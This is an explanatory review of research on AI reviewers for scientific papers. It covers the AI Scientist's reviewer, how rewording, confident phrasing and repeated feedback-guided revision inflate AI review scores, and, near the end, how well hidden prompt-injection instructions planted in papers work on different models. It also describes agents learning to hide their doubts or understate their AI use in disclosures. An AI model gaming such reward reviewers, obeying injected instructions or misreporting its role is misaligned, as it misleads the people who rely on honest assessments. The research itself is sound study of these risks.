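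They also tried dropping the review and asking only whether a paper contained fabricated or unsupported material. In this test, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. If a tenth of all submissions were fabricated, the probability that a flagged paper was one of them would be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.98}{0.1 \times 0.98 + 0.9 \times 0.84} \approx 0.115$$

A warning would therefore raise the probability that a paper is fabricated only from 10% to 11.5%. When o3 checked for fabrication as part of a full review, it flagged 82% of fabricated papers and 45% of real ones, so a flag would raise the probability to about 17%.

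All three reviewers date from spring 2025, so these acceptance rates may not reflect how current models perform. Given the progress on SPOT, a newer reviewer would probably find more of the gaps in proofs and might be more suspicious of extraordinary gains. But if invented results are plausible and consistent with each other, neither an AI nor a human reviewer can detect them without the code and logs. Jiang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better.

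In one respect, the test was easier for the reviewers than training would be. The model that wrote the papers had no information about the reviewers or their scores, whereas an agent in training would receive a score after every attempt.

### Advice for an author, or a score for an agent?

A reviewer's job is easier when the author is honest, because both want the same thing. An honest author fixes real flaws, ignores mistaken objections, and has no reason to hide anything. NeurIPS, which offered Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to its authors in 2026, relies on this. The organizers warn in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* (Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues) that PAT may flag correct statements or miss real flaws, and they leave authors to check its feedback. Reviewers never see the feedback, and each paper can go through the tool only once.

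The same feedback is useful to an author who only wants a better score. If a tool flags a proof step that doesn't follow, an honest author will fix the step or drop the theorem, but a dishonest one could bury the step in a longer derivation and rerun the tool until it no longer flags the problem. A tool that finds 90% of accidental errors could find far fewer of the errors that remain, because this process selects for errors the tool misses.

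King and Worthington's proposals for journals treat the two tasks differently. As Turner describes one of them, a journal would publish its official review prompt, and authors would revise their papers against it before submitting. The editor would also read a second AI review from a private prompt, which authors could not practise on, and would call in human reviewers for hard cases. A reinforcement learning agent, however, practises on whichever reviewer supplies its reward, even if the prompt is secret, because its scores gradually reveal what that reviewer rewards.

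## How good was the AI Scientist's reviewer, and how did AI-written papers fare at real venues?

The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research, includes an LLM reviewer that predicts conference decisions about as well as one human committee predicts another's. The reviewer is much more lenient than a human committee, though, and its latest version accepted about half of the papers the conference had rejected. One of the system's own papers scored high enough with human reviewers for a workshop to accept it, despite a serious flaw in the experiment.

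### How the reviewer works

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, described a system that proposes an idea, edits a starter program, runs experiments and writes a paper, for less than $15 per paper. To judge the results, they built a reviewer from GPT-4o:

1. A program extracts the text of the paper, and the model fills in the NeurIPS review form with strengths, weaknesses, several scores and a preliminary decision. The prompt includes one example review.
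2. The model rereads and revises its review over five rounds, a step called self-reflection.
3. The system produces five such reviews.
4. The model then acts as an area chair and combines them into a single meta-review.
5. The paper counts as accepted if its overall score is at least 6 out of 10.

The last step replaces the model's own decision, which was unreliable. Without a threshold, GPT-4o rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

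Lu and colleagues designed the system to use these reviews when it proposes its next ideas. In the reported runs, they skipped that step to save time, so the system did not optimize its papers against the reviewer.

### How well it predicted decisions

*Nature* published an updated account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, in March 2026 (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The preprint of the same title, by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), details a new reviewer based on OpenAI's o4-mini. This reviewer keeps the five reviews and the meta-review but drops self-reflection and the example, which no longer helped consistently.

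Both versions predicted ICLR decisions. The table compares them with the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and the other's as predictions:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reviewer, 500 papers from ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 31% | 39% | 0.57 |
| o4-mini reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% | 0.62 |
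| o4-mini reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% | 0.67 |
| Second NeurIPS 2021 committee | 0.66 | 17% | 52% | 0.49 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the judge also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. For the GPT-4o reviewer, that is (0.61 + 0.69) / 2 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a judge that ignores the papers.

Sakana AI, the company behind the system, announced that the new reviewer "matches human performance". Its balanced accuracy does match that of human reviewers, but it errs toward accepting papers, while they err toward rejecting them. Its error rates imply that it accepted 58% of the 2017–2024 papers and 66% of the 2025 papers, while ICLR had accepted 35% and 44% of the same papers. ICLR had rejected about half of the papers that the reviewer accepted.

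The higher F1 scores are not evidence that the reviewer judges papers better than people do. F1 does not count correct rejections, so it favours a judge that accepts many papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted nearly every paper and scored 0.55, also above the human score of 0.49. On the 2025 papers, a judge that accepted every paper would have scored 0.61.

The 2024 paper also reports that the GPT-4o reviewer's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.14 with each other. But any reviewer's scores correlate more strongly with an average than with another individual's scores. One human reviewer should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, slightly higher than the model's 0.18.

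### Why the comparison with people is loose

Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact, because the human figures come from another conference with different papers. They used these two conferences because ICLR is the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions, and NeurIPS 2021 ran the only recent experiment with two committees.

The human row also describes whole committees, each with several reviewers and an area chair. A committee is harder to match than one reviewer, so in this respect the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage.

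In another respect, the evaluation made the model's task easier, because the accepted ICLR papers were final versions, which authors had improved after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. Final versions also normally carry a header stating that ICLR published them. If the extracted text kept that header, the model could have used it to identify accepted papers, though its modest accuracy suggests that it didn't.

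One sentence in the prompt can remove some of the reviewer's leniency or add to it, changing the verdict on a large share of papers. In a separate test, Yamada and colleagues told the o4-mini reviewer to reject papers when unsure. It then accepted 18% of previously rejected papers instead of 45%, and its balanced accuracy barely changed. With the opposite instruction, it accepted 88% of the rejected papers.

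### Scores for the system's own papers

The 2024 abstract says that the AI Scientist can write papers that exceed the acceptance threshold of a top conference, as judged by its own reviewer. That depended on which reviewer did the judging. The 2026 preprint gives new scores for what appear to be nearly the same papers, since the numbers of ideas and finished papers almost match. These are the scores for papers on diffusion models, a method for generating data such as images:

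| Model that wrote the papers | GPT-4o reviewer: average (highest) | o4-mini reviewer: average (highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.82 (6) | 2.97 (4) |
| GPT-4o | 3.70 (5) | 2.81 (3) |
| DeepSeek Coder | 3.32 (5) | 2.61 (3) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.30 (3) | 1.30 (2) |

Both reviewers rank the four models in the same order, but under the newer one no paper comes near a 6.

Lu and colleagues also examined one of these papers closely. The paper named the wrong hardware and described a result that had become 3.3% worse as a 3.3% "improvement". The automated review mentioned neither problem. It included reasonable requests for more varied data and a better theoretical justification, but also a question about an "autoencoder aggregator", although the code changes printed for the paper contain no autoencoder.

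### An independent test

Beel and colleagues ran the first version of the system themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025). According to a summary in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. The system also presented established techniques as new. It was using models from 2024 when it made these errors.

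The system's own reviewer rejected all seven manuscripts. This is weak evidence that it can identify bad papers, because it also rejected nine of ten test papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted. Beel and colleagues may have used the model's own verdicts, which were similarly harsh in the 2024 test when no threshold replaced them.

### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

The second version of the system, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), no longer needs a starter program. Its makers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative and unexpected results. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

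One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions and above the acceptance bar. The other two scored below the bar. Yamada and colleagues had agreed with the organizers beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, because researchers had not yet settled how to treat AI-generated work.

The successful paper tested whether a neural network generalizes better to new arithmetic expressions if training penalizes abrupt changes in its internal representations. It found no benefit. When the makers checked the paper and its code, they found several problems:

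- About 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data.
- The text suggested that the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, when it actually applied to the representations of the inputs.
- It credited a textbook, not the original 1997 paper, for the type of network it used.
- One caption misinterpreted a graph, and another graph contradicted a claim in the text.

The overlap is the most serious problem. A network can get a repeated example right by memorizing it, so the test was a poor measure of generalization, the paper's subject.

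The two reviews the makers had permission to publish mention none of these problems. The more confident reviewer, who gave the 7, described the penalty as applying to hidden states, which is the misreading the makers had worried about. The other gave a 6 with a confidence of 2, the level for reviewers who probably missed central parts of the paper. Neither could easily have found the overlap without the code.

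### What a workshop acceptance shows

This workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main ICLR conference. If it had picked papers at random, three submissions would have produced about two acceptances on average, and at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.3^3 \approx 0.97$$

One success out of three therefore shows that an AI-written paper could pass as ordinary workshop material, not that the system's papers were better than the other submissions. The system's makers judged the accepted paper borderline for a workshop and thought none of the three good enough for the main conference. The workshop's theme also helped, because a paper about a failed idea could still suit it.

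People wrote none of the text or code, but they chose which outputs to use. According to the 2026 preprint, the successful paper came from one of 25 ideas, one of eight experimental runs and one of 24 write-ups. This is best-of-n selection with people as the judges. The system would have written the same paper without them, as its developers point out, but the paper's success is weak evidence of how good the system's typical paper was.

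Two other companies ran similar trials in which people did more of the work. Yamada and colleagues, who are competitors, report that people wrote the related-work sections for a system called Carl and made the figures for one called Zochi. They also report that reviewers on average recommended rejecting each of Carl's papers, even though the papers were submitted to a track with lower standards.

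### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as first author. Humans could be co-authors if they disclosed who did what. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three LLM reviewers scored every complete submission, human experts assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organizers accepted 48 after considering both. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), whose makers had submitted a paper to the conference, reports that the LLM reviewers were based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with sample ICLR reviews in their prompts.

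If all the accepted papers came from those 79, as seems likely, the organizers rejected 31 papers that the LLM reviewers had ranked near the top. We can't tell from the conference how many good papers the LLM reviewers missed, because no human expert assessed the other 174. Range restriction would also affect any correlation between human and AI scores, because it would cover only papers the LLM reviewers had ranked highly.

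*AiraXiv* (2026) reports that AI scores predicted human decisions with an AUC of 0.78 on a platform open to both human and AI authors, where the decisions covered a wider range of papers. The AI reviewers scored AI-generated papers lower than human-written ones, among both the accepted and the rejected papers, which is some evidence against the worry that AI reviewers favour AI writing. Resubmitted papers generally scored higher than first versions, but authors had revised them using the AI reviewers' comments, so the papers may have improved or may only have become a better match for those reviewers' preferences.

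### Can a judge tell poor AI papers from sound ones?

A reviewer that supplies rewards should at least prefer a good human paper to a weak AI-written one on the same problem. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing 390 AI-generated papers, 247 of them from Agents4Science, with human-written papers of the same type that leading venues had accepted. The AI Scientist's reviewer scored the human paper higher in 61.5% of pairs, and CycleReviewer in 68.5%, where chance is 50%. Both ran on small or older models, so reviewers using current models may do better.

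Oh and colleagues then built six measures of what they call scientific slop, meaning gaps in the reasoning that connects a paper's parts. These gaps include repeated passages, citations with no stated relation to other work, and tables that no other section mentions. Together, the six measures identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, while the measure of unmentioned tables alone identified it in 90.5%.

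Missing cross-references are typical of AI-written papers, though, and don't make a result wrong. Human-written ICLR papers with more slop did receive lower review scores, so the slop measures are related to quality as reviewers see it. But they are easy to satisfy without improving the research. When Oh and colleagues gave a language model the definitions and locations of the problems and asked it to revise, the slop scores improved but the reasoning didn't. The model removed one repeated sentence along with four citations the paper needed, and scattered references to three sections, three tables and two figures through one conclusion. A second method prevented most of this damage by checking every change against the experiment's records and undoing those without support.

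Code and logs also help a judge find errors. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of two research systems that looked for problems such as leaked test data and results chosen after the fact. The overlap in the workshop paper is the same kind of error. An auditor with only the manuscript was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% when it also had the code and logs. Many developers don't publish what such an audit needs. Ding and colleagues found that code was available for 83% of 24 research systems, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

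### Papers that nobody selected

By October 2026, agents could finish such projects far more reliably. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own questions within the broad area of societal problems that open data can help study. Fujimura reported all five runs of the final system. Each produced a complete paper in 6.5 to 11.7 hours, and another model could reproduce the numbers in every first draft from the records.

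Two outside models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, then reviewed each final paper twice. They saw only the paper and knew that an AI had written it.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score (1–10) | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Good enough for a workshop | Yes in all 10 reviews | Yes in 3, borderline in 7 |
| Good enough for a top conference | Borderline or no | No in all 10 |

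Nobody calibrated these scores against human decisions. As a rough comparison, Gemini 4 Argon gave ICLR 2027 submissions an average score of 6.6 in Leysen and colleagues' experiment, which used a different prompt and little reasoning. The agents' papers may therefore be clearly weaker than a typical conference submission, as scored by that model. Both reviewers rated the papers high for correctness and low for novelty, generality and clarity. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they described the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design.

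The most serious error was in interpretation. As a planned control, one agent shuffled the data that supposedly improved its predictions. The shuffled data changed the results as much as the real data did, but the draft's abstract still presented the improvement as a finding. A reviewing model with access to the records detected the error, and the agent corrected the abstract.

### How venues have responded

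Some venues now try to limit AI-written submissions. Oh and colleagues note that the preprint server arXiv has restricted survey papers and that conference organizers have begun to screen submissions with AI detectors. Binoculars, the best of the three detectors they tested, caught only 24% of the AI-generated papers at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones. Its results also don't show whether the research is sound, because it only detects AI-written text.

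Liu and colleagues built a mathematical model of why partial measures might fail. Authors choose between exploratory research and research aimed at acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. Let $x$ be the share of authors who aim at acceptance and $y$ the share of superficial reviews. The extra payoff from each shortcut is

$$D_{\text{author}} = \alpha + \beta y \qquad\qquad D_{\text{reviewer}} = \gamma + \kappa x$$

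If $\beta$ is positive, authors gain more from aiming at acceptance when more reviews are superficial. Reviewers, in turn, gain more from reviewing superficially when more authors aim at acceptance, if $\kappa$ is positive, because those authors submit more papers and increase the workload. For example, if $\alpha = -0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, authors gain from aiming at acceptance only when more than 40% of reviews are superficial.

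When both payoffs change sign somewhere between 0 and 1, the community has two stable states, one where everyone explores and reviews carefully and one where everyone takes the shortcut. A small reform in the second state doesn't last, because each side still does better by taking the shortcut as long as the other does. A large enough temporary push, such as paying for careful reviews, can move the community to the first state for good. Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so the model doesn't show which state any real conference is in.

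## Can wording, flattery or hidden instructions raise a score?

Rewording a paper can raise the score an AI reviewer gives it, even when the methods and results stay the same. One automated rewrite usually adds half a point or less on a ten-point scale. Repeated revision using the reviewer's feedback has added more than a full point. Hidden instructions work very well on some models and hardly at all on others.

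### One automated rewrite

A presentation-only rewrite changes a paper's wording, framing or layout but not its methods or results. Baumann and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, rewrite 60 submissions to ICLR 2026. The rewriting model received the paper and one AI review of it, and produced a new version in a single pass for about $0.25, with no human checking. The combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers gave 24 conditions.

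Scores rose by 0.45 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every condition. One of the four prompts was an open request to attack the reviewer, so the average reflects more than ordinary editing. But the other three prompts account for 18 of the 24 conditions, so milder requests evidently raised scores too.

The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average similarity between two papers' abstracts and introductions rose by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529 on a scale where 1 means identical. It isn't clear which papers this figure covers, because Baumann and colleagues report 6,903 pairs, which would take 118 papers, while 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs.

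### Which changes matter most

A rewrite changes many things at once. To separate them, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, produced 4,080 rewrites of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions. In most of these, the rewriting model (GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8) pushed one feature of the text in one direction, for example toward bolder or more modest claims of novelty. Five AI reviewers then scored every version. The table gives the average change from the original paper's score:

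| Feature of the text | Pushed up | Pushed down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

For the first two features, the gap corresponds to a difference of 12 or 13 percentage points in how often a paper scored 6 or higher. Complex vocabulary made almost no difference. This is hard to reconcile with Zheng's finding that language models gave higher scores to papers with long words in their abstracts, but that finding was a correlation across different papers and came from older models.

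Rewriting doesn't raise scores by itself. The average change across all twelve kinds of rewrite was close to zero, and one reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, tended to score rewritten papers below the originals.

After rewriting, low scores tended to rise and high scores to fall. With the standard review prompt, putting more emphasis on the evidence added 1.05 points to papers that the AI reviewer had first scored between 1 and 3, and took 0.19 points off papers first scored 8 or higher. Much of this pattern is probably regression to the mean, rather than a sign that weak papers gain more from rhetoric. A paper with an unusually low score was often unlucky, and will tend to score higher the next time whatever happens to its text. In the lowest group, even rewrites meant to weaken a paper raised its score. When Li and colleagues grouped papers by their human scores, which aren't affected by chance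 variation in the AI reviewer's scores, weak papers didn't consistently gain more than strong ones.

Combining all six upward changes raised scores by an average of 0.38 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting, but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did. With the standard prompt, a second pass by Opus increased the gain from 0.29 to 0.41, and a third added little.

Li and colleagues also tried a strict review prompt that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the reviewers were no less sensitive to rhetoric. The average gap between the upward and downward versions was 0.34 points, compared with 0.27 under the standard prompt.

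### Confident and cautious wording

In October 2026, *Style over Substance?* tested a narrower change on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in more confident language and once in more cautious language, with instructions to keep the content of every claim the same. Six AI reviewers scored both versions:

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score | Average scores (confident / cautious) |
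|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

All six reviewers favoured the confident versions, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. The threshold is close to Claude's average score, so its decisions changed between versions more often than they would with a threshold elsewhere on the scale.

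Most of the effect was a penalty for caution. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. However, the cautious rewrites changed the amount of hedging much more. They raised it from 1.5 hedging expressions per thousand words to 13.6, while the confident rewrites lowered it only to 0.8, because machine-learning papers contain few hedges to begin with.

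Still, a follow-up test on three of the reviewers suggests that the hedges themselves lower scores. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three, while adding emphatic words to the cautious versions didn't reliably raise them. Li and colleagues similarly found that modest claims of novelty lowered scores more than bold ones raised them. An agent trained on such scores would learn to leave out its doubts, including those a careful scientist would want to state. Averaging several reviews wouldn't remove this incentive, since all six reviewers give confident writing higher scores.

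### Repeated revision with the reviewer's feedback

The largest gains came from an agent described in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, June 2026). The agent revises a paper for up to eight rounds, reading the AI reviewer's comments each time and keeping a revision only if the reviews improve. It can rewrite the framing and discussion but not the experiments, figures, equations or numbers. Yang, Sha and colleagues tested it on more than 500 recent preprints with mid-range initial scores.

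Average scores rose by 1.47 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5-mini. Across the three reviewers, 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. All three models date from 2025, and the scores of newer models may be harder to raise. GPT-5.5 was among the steadier reviewers in both later experiments.

On a subset of papers, Yang and colleagues compared the system with simpler methods:

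| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | +0.46 | +0.27 |
| Repeated revision of the whole paper, with no aim of gaming the reviewer | +0.90 | +0.55 |
| The full system | +1.53 | +1.02 |

The third row may matter most for training. An agent that kept revising its paper, without being told to exploit anything, got more than half of the full system's gain.

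When a system keeps the highest-scoring of several versions, some of the gain may be chance, because it also selects for lucky scores. Chance can't explain all of the gain, because revisions tuned to one reviewer model also raised the scores from another, and a lucky score from the first model wouldn't raise the second model's score.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that a second pass guided by a review did no better on average than a second pass without one. Two differences in design could explain this. Yang and colleagues used the target reviewer's own comments, while Li and colleagues used feedback from the rewriting model, and only one of their two rewriting models (GPT-5.5) was also among the five reviewers that later scored the papers. Yang and colleagues also discarded revisions that failed, while Li and colleagues kept whatever the second pass produced. Discarding failures probably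 matters more than the advice, and reinforcement learning does the same thing on a larger scale.

Scores stopped rising at around 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as results on a single dataset. The reviewers' assessments of a paper's strengths improved in 86.1% of revision rounds, but their criticisms became more severe in 31.6%. Criticisms became more severe even in 15.8% of the rounds where the score rose.

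### Isn't clearer writing a real improvement?

A higher score for a rewritten paper isn't necessarily a mistake, because conferences ask reviewers to assess clarity and a clear paper is more useful. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, points out that a new account of earlier work may explain what is novel about a paper or merely make the same contribution look bigger. It's impossible to tell which from the score alone. Each of the four experiments has some answer to the objection that the higher scores may be deserved, but some answers are much stronger than others.

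Baumann and colleagues counted words in their rewrites and found more hedges and more emphatic words such as "robust". The more substantial additions were mostly interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Some of the rewrites therefore made the papers worse, but a word count can't rule out that the text also became clearer. Scores rose despite the extra hedging, so other changes must have outweighed it. They also argue that if one automated reviewer shaped how everyone wrote, the loss of variety would be a problem even if each paper became more readable.

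Li and colleagues found that changes in the overall score mostly went along with changes in the contribution and soundness scores. If the rewrites had worked by making papers clearer, the presentation score should have moved most. This is only limited evidence against that explanation, because contribution and soundness probably carry more weight in the overall score anyway, and the same pattern could appear if a model reviewed an unchanged paper twice. Stronger evidence is that versions with bolder and more modest novelty claims differed more in contribution and soundness scores than in presentation scores.

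However, their rewrites may not have preserved the content perfectly. Automatic checks covered citations, equations, code and similar elements, but not the reported values and comparisons, for which the prompt was the only safeguard. A version that plays down the comparison with rival methods may tell the reader less, in which case a lower score is partly fair.

*Style over Substance?* has a cleaner test, though it wasn't designed as one. It also rewrote each paper in grammatically correct native and non-native English styles. AI reviewers praised the presentation of the native-style versions more often and criticized it less, but none of the six gave them significantly higher overall scores. Confident wording did raise scores. However, the confident and cautious versions differ slightly in meaning, since "may improve" is a weaker claim than "improves", and an automatic measure of factual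 consistency was lowest for the cautious rewrites (0.895, compared with 0.963 to 0.982 for the others).

Yang and colleagues give the most convincing evidence that wording can raise a score. Edits that changed how a paper interpreted its results or described its place among earlier work were kept in 45 to 49% of the rounds that used them, compared with fewer than 30% for edits that polished the prose or tidied tables. One paper tested its method on two datasets, which the reviewer had said were too few for a leading conference. The revised paper still used two datasets, but the reviewer listed them as a strength and the score rose from 3 to 6.

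Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dycke and Gurevych tested whether automated reviewers give a paper a lower score when its argument is broken. Of 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers, 391 had a change that broke a step the argument depended on, and the other 540 had harmless surface edits. The scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, although irrelevant changes of wording did affect them.

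### Praise, prestige and labels

None of these experiments tested flattery in the ordinary sense, such as a compliment to the reviewer or a confident reply to a criticism. Their results on confident wording suggest that a confident reply might raise the score, but the reviewer might also notice that the reply contains no new evidence.

Studies of author prestige and answer labels come closer to testing appeals to authority. Leysen and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI reviewers rated identical manuscripts higher when the authors came from prestigious institutions, although at least one other audit found no such effect. They also cite a study in which language models preferred answers labelled as written by an expert or a human to answers labelled as machine-written. The models' explanations never mentioned the label, so reading the explanations wouldn't have exposed the bias.

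Hiding the authors' names removes the prestige cue for language-model reviewers, as it does for human ones. The text may still contain statements about who did the work, and conferences increasingly require one such statement.

### Statements about AI use

From 2027, ICLR requires authors to state in every submission how they used AI. Leysen and colleagues tested how this statement affects AI reviews by replacing only the statement in the 150 submissions in their sample and collecting 23,652 reviews.

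Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change the average rating, which stayed within 0.13 points of the rating under a statement of no AI use. Some reviewers gave lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step. When asked only for a rating, Gemini 4 Argon gave 0.48 points less and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 0.19 less. The decision model Jev's rating fell by 0.11, and the other three reviewers showed no significant penalty.

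Every reviewer penalized papers that claimed an AI had done everything, but the size of the penalty depended heavily on how the researchers asked for the rating. Gemini 3.8 Flash took off 4.12 points when it gave only a rating and 0.51 when it wrote a review first.

Small penalties can still reverse decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, then added a disclosure to one accepted paper at a time, stating that an agent had done the work. When the three reviewers that significantly penalized the disclosure gave only a rating, they rejected 13 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers than a second review without it would have. With a finer version of Jev's score that averages over its probabilities, the increase was 77 points. A finer scale leaves many papers just above the cutoff, where a slight drop in score is enough to get them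 rejected.

If every draft in a training group carries the same statement, a uniform penalty for it cancels out. But if the agent writes the statement itself, it can raise its reward by understating its role, so training would teach it to be dishonest. Leysen and colleagues suggest that venues keep requiring the statement but consider hiding it from the AI reviewer, which would also remove this incentive during training.

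### Do AI reviewers favour AI-assisted papers?

At first sight they do. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, using vocabulary to estimate which texts a language model had helped to write. In the 2024 and 2025 ICLR data, the average ratings were:

| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
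| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews were kinder to both groups, but by 0.38 points more to LLM-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area left that figure unchanged.

The papers in the two rows aren't equally good, however, so the analysis also compared the two ratings of the same paper for 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra leniency shrank to 0.10 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.058). When these papers were also split into four quality levels, based on one human review set aside for that purpose, the effect wasn't significant at any level.

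The first result came mostly from leniency toward weak papers. LLM-assisted reviews rated the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, regardless of who had written the papers, and LLM-assisted papers were more common in the weakest group (6.2%) than in the strongest (2.2%). A judge that gave every paper a 6.5 would similarly look most generous to whichever group people rate lowest, even though it favoured no one. Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o came close to this, with ratings almost always between 6 and 7.

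The correction doesn't rule out some favouritism. The comparison by quality included only 333 LLM-assisted papers, and a regression on the same data still found a significant effect of about half a point among papers of middling quality. Leysen and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models preferred machine-written text, but the scores on *AiraXiv* showed the opposite pattern.

Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting raised scores more with GPT reviewers than with Claude, and they attribute this to models preferring their own family's text. But both of their rewriting models were GPTs, so GPT reviewers may instead raise their scores more for any rewrite, whichever model wrote it. Li and colleagues used rewriters from two companies, and all five reviewers, including GPT-5.5, gave larger gains to Claude Opus 4.8's combined rewrites than to GPT-5.5's. In that experiment,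 the rewriter's skill mattered more than whether it came from the reviewer's model family.

### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection means placing text in a document so that a language model treats it as an instruction. In a paper, the text can be hidden from human readers, for example by making it white on a white page. According to Wang and colleagues, an audit in July 2025 found 18 public preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, most of them asking for a favourable assessment or particular content in the review.

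The effect of such instructions varies widely between models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* inserted one hidden instruction into 898 papers and had 12 models review them with and without it. For each model, the table shows how many of the papers scored below 8 without the instruction reached 8 or more with it. It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which scored too few papers below 8 to be informative.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
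|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 52.8% | 57.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.1% | 46.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
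| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models aren't necessarily safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came out in May 2026, after GPT-5.4, and the instruction worked on it for more than 60% of papers at every venue. One test also isn't enough to establish how robust a model is, since the same instruction worked on GPT-4o-mini for 92% of the ICLR 2023 papers but 26% of the ICLR 2025 ones. In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction mattered most.

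The threshold of 8 makes strict models look more resistant. GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 99% of all papers below 8 before any instruction was added, so an instruction would have had to raise its scores a lot to reach the threshold. But these models were also more resistant when any increase in score was counted. GPT-5.4's score rose for only 7 to 13% of papers, and some of those increases could be ordinary variation between two reviews.

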